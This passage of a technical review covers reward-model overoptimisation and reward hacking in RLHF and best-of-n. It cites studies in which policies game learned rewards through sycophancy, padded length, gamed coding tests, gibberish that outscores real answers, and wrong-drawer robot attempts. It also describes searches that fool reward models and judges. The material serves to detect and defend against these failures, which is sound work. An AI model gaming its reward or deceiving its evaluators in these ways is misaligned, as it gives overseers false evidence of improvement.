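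Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* how late overoptimisation can appear. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. It then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by more than 21 points by step 600, so a 100-step pilot would have shown only improvement in both subjects.

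If the judge's scores never fall, however far the developer optimises the policy, the judge may be unable to detect the harm. The developer can test this by planting a fault in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to the reward to study how policies exploit them. A developer could do the same on a small scale by adding a point to the proxy reward whenever a response praises itself. If the judge rates the resulting policy highly, the trial can't be relied on to detect subtler faults.

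### How many judgments a trial needs

Suppose the judge sees one response from the optimised policy and one from the base policy for each prompt, and picks the better one. If the optimised policy's true win rate is p, the number of comparisons needed to tell it from 50% is about

$$N = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_\alpha + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The test then has a 5% chance of passing a policy that is no better than the base policy, and an 80% chance of passing one with win rate p.

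| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |

With 620 comparisons, the optimised policy passes if it wins at least 331, or 53.4%.

These figures assume that every comparison has a winner. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses separately from 0 to 100, and 60% of pairs tied. At that rate, 620 decisive comparisons would take about 1,550 pairs. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, only 4% tied. Picking the better response this way captured 61% of the possible gain, compared with 21% for the separate scores. This is a good reason to have the judge compare responses directly, though a developer should show each pair in both orders, because model judges often favour a response for its position.

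The comparisons also have to use different prompts because, as Shah and Li point out, repeated samples for one prompt aren't independent observations. If a developer makes ten comparisons on each of 62 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 620 comparisons carry about as much information as 170 independent ones.

A policy with a good win rate can still have rare but serious faults, so we need to estimate their frequency separately. If a policy gives a bad response with probability q, the chance of seeing none in N outputs is (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 1%, this falls below 5% at N = 299. If about 300 outputs contain no bad responses, we can therefore be 95% confident that the policy gives one at most 1% of the time.

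Getting the same assurance from the base policy's responses requires judging far more of them. In the worst case, best-of-n picks a bad response whenever one appears among the n. To keep the chance of that below 1%, bad responses must make up less than about 0.01/n of the base policy's output, and showing this takes roughly 300n samples with no bad responses among them. For best-of-64, that is about 19,200 base responses, compared with 300 selected ones.

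Generating the 300 selected responses still takes 19,200 samples from the base policy, but the judge has to read only those 300. They also show what the reward model selects, so the developer needn't assume the worst case. With reinforcement learning, the case for testing the policy itself is even stronger, because the policy may write responses that never appear in a base-policy sample of any practical size.

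The number 300 depends on the judge recognising every bad response. If it recognises only half of them, the developer needs 600 clean outputs. To show that bad responses make up less than 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000. A deliberate search for failures is usually a better use of that effort.

### Writing the rule beforehand

A decision rule for a chatbot might require that, at the intended budget, the policy wins at least 331 of 620 comparisons and gives no seriously bad response in 300 outputs, and that at twice the budget it still wins more than half. The developer should check how often such a rule would reject a good policy. If the true rate of bad responses is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 300 contains at least one about a quarter of the time. A developer who would accept that rate could instead test about 470 outputs and allow one bad response, which gives the same 95% assurance.

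A rule set in advance can still be badly chosen. Wang had decided to count a judge as fooled when it accepted half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. That threshold lay just above the level where the strongest judge's curve flattened out, so small differences between runs determined which ones crossed it. Under this rule, policy size appeared to matter only with the strongest judge, but that effect disappeared at a lower threshold, which Wang had also set in advance. Wang published the rule's result along with the reasons for not accepting it. A developer who overrides a release rule should likewise record its result and the reasons for overriding it, or the rule will offer little protection against wishful thinking.

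### Robots that opened the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CRITICHACK* that a trial can miss harm if the judge records only overall success. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has carried out its instruction. They completed five training runs of 5,040 attempts each and read the true outcomes from the simulator. For comparison, they also trained on the simulator's measure of completion.

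| Outcome | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Opened the wrong drawer instead | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer would have passed the usual checks. Task success rose, and before training a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But a success scored higher than a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of the failures, and most of the others achieved little and scored low, so the overall figure was still high.

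The average scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Both outcomes could therefore replace low-scoring failures, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts.

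This suggests that, before training, a developer can run the base policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. The researchers used 120 to 512 attempts, and the check predicted the direction of change in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The check flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

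The effect also appeared on a real robot. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion, with 120 trials each. The studies cover only two tasks, and the check works only for kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. A language-model developer could apply the check to invented citations, for example, by comparing the average score of responses that contain one with the average score of all responses to the same prompts.

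### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward was a hand-made formula, not a learned reward model. It was a weighted sum of citation count, legal-term count and response length, put on a common scale and weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and it did not include correctness. Over 476 training steps the proxy reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

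The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" fell from 90% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the software cut responses off at 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they were cut off before reaching the answer. The trained model answered about 35 questions and got 66% of them right, compared with 56% before training, but with so few answers the difference may be chance.

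This was a single run with a deliberately crude proxy, so it can't tell us how often learned reward models cause such a collapse, but it shows why a trial should record missing and truncated answers separately from wrong ones. Raising the token limit or asking for the answer first might have fixed much of the problem, whereas a model that had lost its legal ability would need different training. A short pilot would have been enough to reveal the decline, since accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45.

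### Judges that share the reward model's mistakes

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly. It used the same three features as the proxy and depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed the score close to its maximum for nearly every response, so it could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Language models used as judges can also share a reward model's mistakes, in ways that are harder to see.

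*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that even a panel of strong judge models from three companies can miss that training has made responses worse if the panel uses the same criteria as the reward. The researchers trained policies against a language model that checked each response against a list of criteria. With a strong model as the checker, judges given the same list preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the base policy. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the list mostly rewarded completeness. An independent judge therefore needs its own standard of quality as well as a different underlying model.

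Models from different companies also share errors. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a computer-using agent has finished its task. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which made up at least 48% of its mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings. Adding judges to a panel averages out their individual quirks but, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes, does not remove the biases they share.

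A judge's errors can also change as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would move the judge's curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the proxy rises. They concede that this reasoning fails if training changes how often the judge is wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) makes the same point about new versions of an agent, and cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people, too, more likely to accept its wrong answers.

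Suppose a model judge picks the optimised policy's response 85% of the time when careful human reviewers prefer it, and 35% of the time when they prefer the base policy's. If the reviewers are evenly split, the judge will pick the optimised policy's response 60% of the time overall. The policy would almost certainly pass the 620-comparison test, and more comparisons would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The developer can estimate the judge's two error rates by having reviewers judge a few hundred of the same pairs. These must include responses from the optimised policy, because the judge may be much more accurate on responses from earlier policies.

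### Judges that become targets

A judge stops being independent if the developer keeps using it to make choices. Picking the checkpoint with the best score is a form of best-of-n, with the judge as the proxy. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all as good as the base policy, and the developer tests each one on a separate set of 200 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is 3.5 points, and the best of the 20 will have an average measured win rate of 56.6%. The chance that at least one checkpoint passes a significance test at the 5% level is 64%.

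Wang's results show how easily such a gain could mislead. The largest accuracy gain in any of the 12 pairs was 3.7 points, at the best of 20 to 25 evaluations. This is about one standard error, well within chance variation.

New prompts remove this kind of luck but not the judge's biases. If the judge overrates confident answers, a developer who uses it to choose the checkpoint, learning rate and training data will tend to end up with a confident policy, which the judge will also overrate on new prompts. The final decision therefore needs human reviewers or a judge that nobody has consulted before. The developer should use that judge only once. If the policy fails and goes back for more training, the next final decision needs another unused judge or human reviewers.

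### Pilots that don't predict the full run

A trial supports the improvement claim only for the conditions it tested. In Luo and colleagues' main experiments, which used PPO to train the whole policy, task success rose. They also tried a simpler set-up in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot's movements. With GRPO, the policy concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest, wrong-drawer attempts became dominant, and task success fell in both runs. Because the method and the set-up both changed, the difference can't be attributed to GRPO alone, but a developer who had seen only the PPO results would not have expected success to fall.

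A stronger policy may also find a strategy that a weaker one could not. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained policies of different sizes on nine hand-written proxies for tasks such as traffic control and managing an epidemic. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as policies grew more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

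In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the true goal was mainly to keep journeys short. Small policies let a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger policies stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the motorway, but the stopped car's passengers never reached their destination. The trend among the smaller policies gave no sign of this change.

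The study used small networks with deliberately flawed rewards, and it doesn't show how common such jumps are with learned reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no jump when they repeated one experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, they trained the policy against a weak judge and had strong judges check the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as satisfied. The strong judges rejected about 39% of these criteria at first, and this share rose by about 25 points during training. Three sizes from one model family can't rule out a jump at the next size, so a developer who moves to a stronger policy should at least repeat the pilot and have the new policy's outputs judged again.

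## Searching for bad responses that score well

A pilot run shows what a policy usually writes after a given amount of optimisation, while a search looks for the worst response that the reward model scores highly, whether or not the planned training run would produce it.

Ordinary sampling can miss a rare failure that training is likely to find, because training draws far more samples. If one in a million of the base policy's responses is bad but scores very highly, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing one, while a training run that samples two million has about an 86% chance.

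*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) improve on plain sampling by repeatedly shifting sampling towards partial responses that look likely to end in the failure. These methods estimate how often a model produces a failure that someone has already defined. Finding unknown failures requires a search guided by the reward model's own scores.

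Optimising a policy harder against the reward model often fails to find bad responses that score well. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three times as many steps as gave the best results, then looked for such responses. On three leading reward models, human judges confirmed a failure only 18% to 24% of the time. The overoptimised policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM, a purpose-built search, succeeded 79% to 100% of the time.

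### How Adv-RM finds failures and uses them

Adv-RM needs two reward models, one to test and one for comparison. It trains a second policy to write responses that the tested model scores high and the comparison model scores low. A response earns a good reward only if the tested model scores it above the base policy's average for that prompt. Without this condition, the policy could earn a good reward for responses that both models score low, and in one experiment the success rate fell from 93% to zero. The comparison model's low score has more weight than the tested model's high score. With equal weights, the success rate was 16%, probably because the policy found good responses that both models scored high but by different amounts.

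The researchers keep only responses where the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an above-average response from the base policy and label the base policy's response as preferred, without asking a person to compare the two. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the failures were too similar.

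The table shows how often judges agreed that the response with the higher score was actually the worse of the pair.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The first gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Bad responses that scored well on one model rarely scored well on another, so a developer needs to repeat the search for each new reward model.

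Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In an experiment with a gold model, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was being able to train for longer before harm set in. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training, which is a lot of extra compute for a developer who plans to stop well before the peak.

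### Auditing responses during training

Retraining fixes the failures a search has found, but a policy may later find others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a classifier, the Auditor, that uses the reward model's internal activations to detect exploitation. They also train a policy, the Hacker, to score highly without being detected, and alternate between updating the two.

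When the real policy is later trained, each response's score is multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine. With a power of 2, a response with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with a probability of 0.2 keeps 4%.

They compared this with other defences on three known kinds of exploitation. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

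| Training | Sycophantic answers | Length of summaries (tokens) | Gamed coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 142 | 4% |
| PPO with the original reward model | 68% | 341 | 57% |
| Adv-RM | 48% | 198 | 36% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43% | 184 | 32% |
| Auditor | 36% | 157 | 18% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the difference between them comes from applying the Auditor during training. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. If both reward flattery, their scores for a flattering response won't diverge, and the search will miss it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

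The Auditor's headline error rates may overstate its reliability. Among high-scoring responses, it misclassified only 4% to 9% of genuine ones and 4% to 9% of exploitative ones. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85, where AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random genuine response above a random exploitative one. But Beigi and colleagues report AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for the same three tasks, so the low error rates must come from an easier set of responses. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded summaries fairly well, but Auditors transferred poorly to or from gamed code, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62 (0.5 is chance).

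### Defences that don't carry over

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models together with the models that search engines use to rank passages. Both kinds of model score text, and both can be tested for the same failure, in which a worse text outscores a better one. The researchers trained reward models to resist particular kinds of edit, then tested each model on every kind. For the first three kinds in the table, they edited a rejected response, trying up to 131,000 variants, until it outscored the preferred one. For the last, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and counted any rise in score.

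| Reward model trained to resist | Random typos and word changes | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Natural-sounding word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Several kinds combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Combined training gave the broadest protection. Natural-sounding swaps still nearly always succeeded, but they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Among three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool.

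Combined training also helped when Tamber and colleagues optimised an 8-billion-parameter policy. A judge model preferred the policies trained against the more robust reward models about 46% of the time and those trained against the ordinary one 39% to 43% of the time; the rest were ties. The policies trained against the more robust models also stayed closer to the base policy. Because the researchers compared policies at equal penalty strength rather than equal KL divergence, some of the benefit may come from milder optimisation.

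### What a search that finds nothing is worth

One confirmed counterexample refutes the claim that a reward model never scores bad responses highly, but a search that finds none supports the claim only to the extent that the search was strong and varied.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a reward model has a certain kind of flaw. If the search would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find the flaw only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 41%. The developer can estimate the detection rate by planting known flaws in copies of the reward model and searching those, but the estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

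The size of a search matters as much as its method. Tamber and colleagues found that a defence for a passage-ranking model looked much more effective when they cut the search to about a sixteenth of its size. A developer who reports that a search found no bad responses with high scores should therefore also report how many responses it tried.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, show that a narrow search can miss bad responses that score well. They tested the Skywork model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random gibberish never outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, but when they trained a policy to search outside readable language, 98% to 100% of its gibberish did. With a second reward model, the figure was 93% to 98%. In one experiment, the gibberish scored below the average GPT-5 answer when cut to 1,792 tokens and far above it at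 2,048, so a search limited to shorter texts would have found nothing. Adv-RM would probably have missed these failures too, because its policy writes natural language.

A failure of this kind shows that the reward model can't be trusted under unlimited optimisation, but not that every training run is unsafe. The same Skywork model improved all four policies in the short runs by Shang and colleagues. An ordinary policy would almost never write such gibberish, and a modest optimisation budget makes it even less likely.

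### What an archive of failures proves

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring failure tends to find the same one repeatedly. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) instead builds an archive that keeps the worst failure of each type. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five strengths. An edit counts as a failure only if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one and raises the score.

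Shihab and Afrin proved that coverage limits the average severity of the remaining failures, and the share of cells that can still contain serious ones, but not the severity of the worst failure. A reward model with 96% of its cells searched and repaired can therefore still have a severe failure in the rest. They illustrated this with a simulated archive of 576 cells whose severities they knew, on a scale from 0 to 1.

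| Cells repaired | Worst remaining failure |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage the average severity is only about 0.04, but the worst cell matters more than the average because optimisation selects for whatever scores highest.

A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between failures. Suppose every possible failure lies within a distance r of one that the developer has checked, no checked failure has a severity above ε, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

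$$\text{worst severity} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46, estimated from a real reward model, the limit was 0.48 whether the researchers assumed that 5 cells or 20 had been checked, because at least one kind of edit remained unchecked and r stayed at 1. The limit fell to 0.02 only when they assumed that all 25 had been checked. Even then, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold, because L is only the largest rate of change they observed, and 25 cells can't represent every way to rewrite a solution.

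The archive was more useful for diagnosis. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found failures in 18 of 107 problems. The main cause was padding, in which plausible checking steps follow a wrong answer and raise the average score per step. If a solution has four steps that average 0.6, adding four that average 0.9 raises the average to 0.75. Using the lowest step score instead prevents this, because extra steps cannot raise a minimum, and it cut the number of successful edits from 44 to 1. On a harder set of problems, the number of successful edits fell only from 41 to 19, but the largest rise in score fell from 0.23 to 0.02.

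Retraining the reward model on the failures reduced the number of affected problems from 8 to between 2 and 4, out of 54 problems it had not trained on. The largest score increase shrank from 0.33 to about 0.2, so the worst failures were still serious. Failures collected at random worked just as well for retraining as those from the archive, but the archive also records which kinds of failure the search covered.

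A search can also find nothing because of a software fault. For another reward model, the researchers' program failed to read the scores and returned zero every time, which could have been mistaken for perfect robustness. The researchers excluded the result.

### When the first reward model was right

A search based on disagreement can also flag good responses. Suppose an assistant answers a cooking question with a correct but unusual method. The tested reward model gives the answer a high score, but the comparison model gives it a low one because its training data contained nothing similar. Adv-RM would label the answer as rejected, and retraining on that label would push the tested model towards the comparison model's mistake.

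Bukharin and colleagues used a gold model to measure how well disagreement tracks quality. The correlation was only −0.05 among the base policy's ordinary responses, but −0.70 among the responses that Adv-RM found. Disagreement is therefore useful evidence of a bad response only when it is strong. For this reason, they are wary of penalising disagreement throughout policy training.

Even strong disagreement sometimes flags a response that is no worse than the alternative. Human judges confirmed 83% of the failures found in the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. At that rate, about 170 of every 1,000 added pairs would penalise a response that people considered no worse. Tamber and colleagues judged success by score alone, so some of their natural-sounding edits may have improved the response.

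Several newer methods try to confirm that a response is bad before using it:

- In *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs lists of grading criteria, a response with full marks counts as a failure only if a separate judge confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality.
- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to look for faults that the reward model favours. Its instructions state that an empty list is better than a penalty on genuine quality.
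- *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct reasoning steps, and bases both models' rewards on whether the resulting step is really valid.

A reward model can also score good responses too low. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) searched for both kinds of error and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the responses they found were good or bad. Random changes and prompts based on known biases produced bad responses with high scores, but few good ones with low scores. Adding both kinds of response to the training data made the reward model more robust on average to changes such as misspellings and repetition, without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

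For open-ended tasks, people should check the responses before they enter the training data. Reading 1,000 pairs takes much less work than collecting the original comparisons. A single model judge is a poor substitute for human review. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the Nemotron failures, so a developer who relied on it would have discarded most of the real ones.

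## Setting how far to optimise and when to stop

Keeping optimisation modest gives some protection against faults in the reward model that no search has found, but too low a limit gives up improvement that the reward model could safely have provided. A developer can set an initial limit from theory or a pilot, then stop sooner if an independent judge finds the policy getting worse.

### Units for the budget

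| Unit | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | How far the policy moves on average | Whether the change is harmless, like a new spelling, or rare and dangerous |
| n | How many responses compete for each prompt | How far selection moves the policy, which depends on how varied the responses are |
| Training steps | Computing cost | How far each step moves the policy, which depends on the learning rate and the reward variance |
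| Proxy reward | The improvement that the reward model predicts | How much of that improvement is real |

KL divergence is the best of these for comparing runs that use the same method with different settings. A budget in steps is easy to misread because, without a penalty, 200 steps produce about four times as much divergence as 100. A developer can enforce a KL budget by ending the run when it reaches the limit or by adding a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

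A KL budget from a best-of-n sweep doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses more KL divergence for the same gain. A limit on proxy reward carries over somewhat better. If best-of-n peaked when proxy reward had risen by 1.5 points, the developer should start evaluating the reinforcement learning run closely before its proxy reward has risen that much. But proxy reward is a poor limit by itself, because a policy that finds an exploit can reach the limit without improving.

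### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons can usually withstand more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues work out how much more using a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. When p is larger, comparisons made for one prompt are therefore more useful for others.

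The developer has M comparisons between pairs from the pool, chosen without knowing the rewards or which responses will suit the prompt. The base policy picks a suitable response without regard to reward, so it averages μ. The optimised policy can use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats. Its average gain in gold reward, Δ, then satisfies

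$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M:

- **The limit from K.** Under the base policy, the reward R of the chosen response is normal, so the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality says that a policy within K nats can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
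- **The limit from M.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. At best, the policy picks the best of those 2pM responses or falls back on an average one, which gains at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget no longer raises the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM). With p = 0.01, the figures are:

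| Comparisons | Useful budget | Equivalent n | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 1,600 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 16,000 | 4.2σ |

Ten times as many comparisons justify ten times as large an n, but raise the ceiling by only 17%.

A developer can't calculate a budget directly from this formula, because nobody knows how to measure p. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget would be 6.4 nats if p were 0.001 and 11 nats if it were 0.1. The formula is more useful for estimating how the budget grows with more data. If pM is large, ten times the data adds about 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p. So if a pilot with 30,000 comparisons peaked at 5 nats, a developer with 300,000 similar ones could plan the next pilot around 7 nats.

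The formula is also only an upper limit. To show that a policy can come close to it, the researchers compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their ranking. But this method allows a budget of only about ln(p√(2M)), or 2.0 nats instead of 8.7 for p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons. Both limits grow logarithmically with the number of comparisons, but the gap between them is wide for realistic datasets.

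The theorem also doesn't predict overoptimisation, because its bound stays flat beyond ln(1 + 2pM) rather than falling. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. The harm seen in experiments must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal proxy. Those experiments, rather than the proof, are the basis for the warning against exceeding the budget.

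In their best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the researchers tested how the best achievable gold reward grows with M. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found each proxy's peak gold reward on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A line in log M had an R² of 0.990, which was not significantly different from the √(log M) fit. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

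These fits support the law for the height of the peak, but a developer setting a budget needs to know where the peak is. The experiment also couldn't test budgets above 8.0 nats, the most that its largest n, 8,192, can move a policy. Most importantly, the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, which may need a smaller budget than the formula suggests because it can reach responses that the base policy would almost never write.

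### Stopping when an independent judge finds a decline

Even a well-chosen budget can be too large for a particular run. With early stopping, an independent judge scores the policy at regular checkpoints, and the developer ends the run when the scores fall and keeps the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule that stops the run after two falls in a row.

They tested it in a simulated computing cluster that ran many training jobs. Of the RLHF runs, 60% peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The simulator evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of its training.

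| Rule | Declining runs that it stopped | Stopped runs that were really declining | Healthy jobs that it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |

The last column includes healthy jobs that didn't use RLHF. Counting only healthy RLHF runs, the fixed rule stopped all of them and the two-fall rule stopped about 2.3%. Training loss was a poor signal because it levelled off at about the same time in healthy and declining runs.

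The two-fall rule became less reliable as evaluations became noisier. The simulated declines were between 0.10 and 0.30. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 89% of declining runs and stopped 7% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 70% and stopped 14%. Requiring more falls makes the rule stop fewer runs, because a run that peaks late has few evaluations left. In the main simulation, the rule stopped 93 runs when it required two falls, 57 when it required three and only 2 when it required four. A developer who wants to wait for more falls would therefore need to evaluate more often.

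Zhang and colleagues used only artificial curves, and their healthy runs all kept improving, whereas many real runs level off. If ten evaluations of equally good checkpoints differ only by chance, the scores will fall twice in a row at some point 77% of the time, and three times in a row 23% of the time. Stopping on a true plateau loses little, but a slow improvement can look the same. With 620 comparisons per checkpoint, the standard error of each win rate is 2 points, too large to reveal a half-point gain between checkpoints. Before ending a run, the developer should therefore compare the latest checkpoint directly with the best one on new prompts. A different judge is still needed for the final decision to use the policy, because this one helped to choose the checkpoint.

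Some stopping rules need no judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when an automatic detector found signs of exploitation. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, this gave better results than a KL penalty, according to GPT-4. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric rule also works without a judge, but it depends on an assumed upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Setting the limit too high only stops training too soon, but setting it too low may leave the policy as bad as one trained without early stopping. They suggest estimating the angle with expert judgement where possible, but a developer who has experts available can also ask them to look directly for the decline in true reward.

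### Choosing n at inference time

With best-of-n, the developer can choose n for each prompt while the system is answering. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first draws three responses, fits a normal distribution to their scores, and updates it after each further draw. It stops when the expected improvement in score no longer justifies the computation needed for another response.

If scores follow a known normal distribution and the best so far is one standard deviation above the mean, one more response will raise the best score by 0.083 standard deviations on average. If the best is two standard deviations above the mean, the expected rise is 0.0085. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems, the method used an average of 6.5 responses instead of 32, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%.

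This saves computation but doesn't protect against a faulty reward model. If the model greatly overrates a bad response, the high score can make the method stop and return that response. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also frame the choice as a trade-off between score and computation. But generating more responses can do harm even when computation is not a constraint. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n increased. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n remains open to exploitation even when the aim is only a higher win rate.

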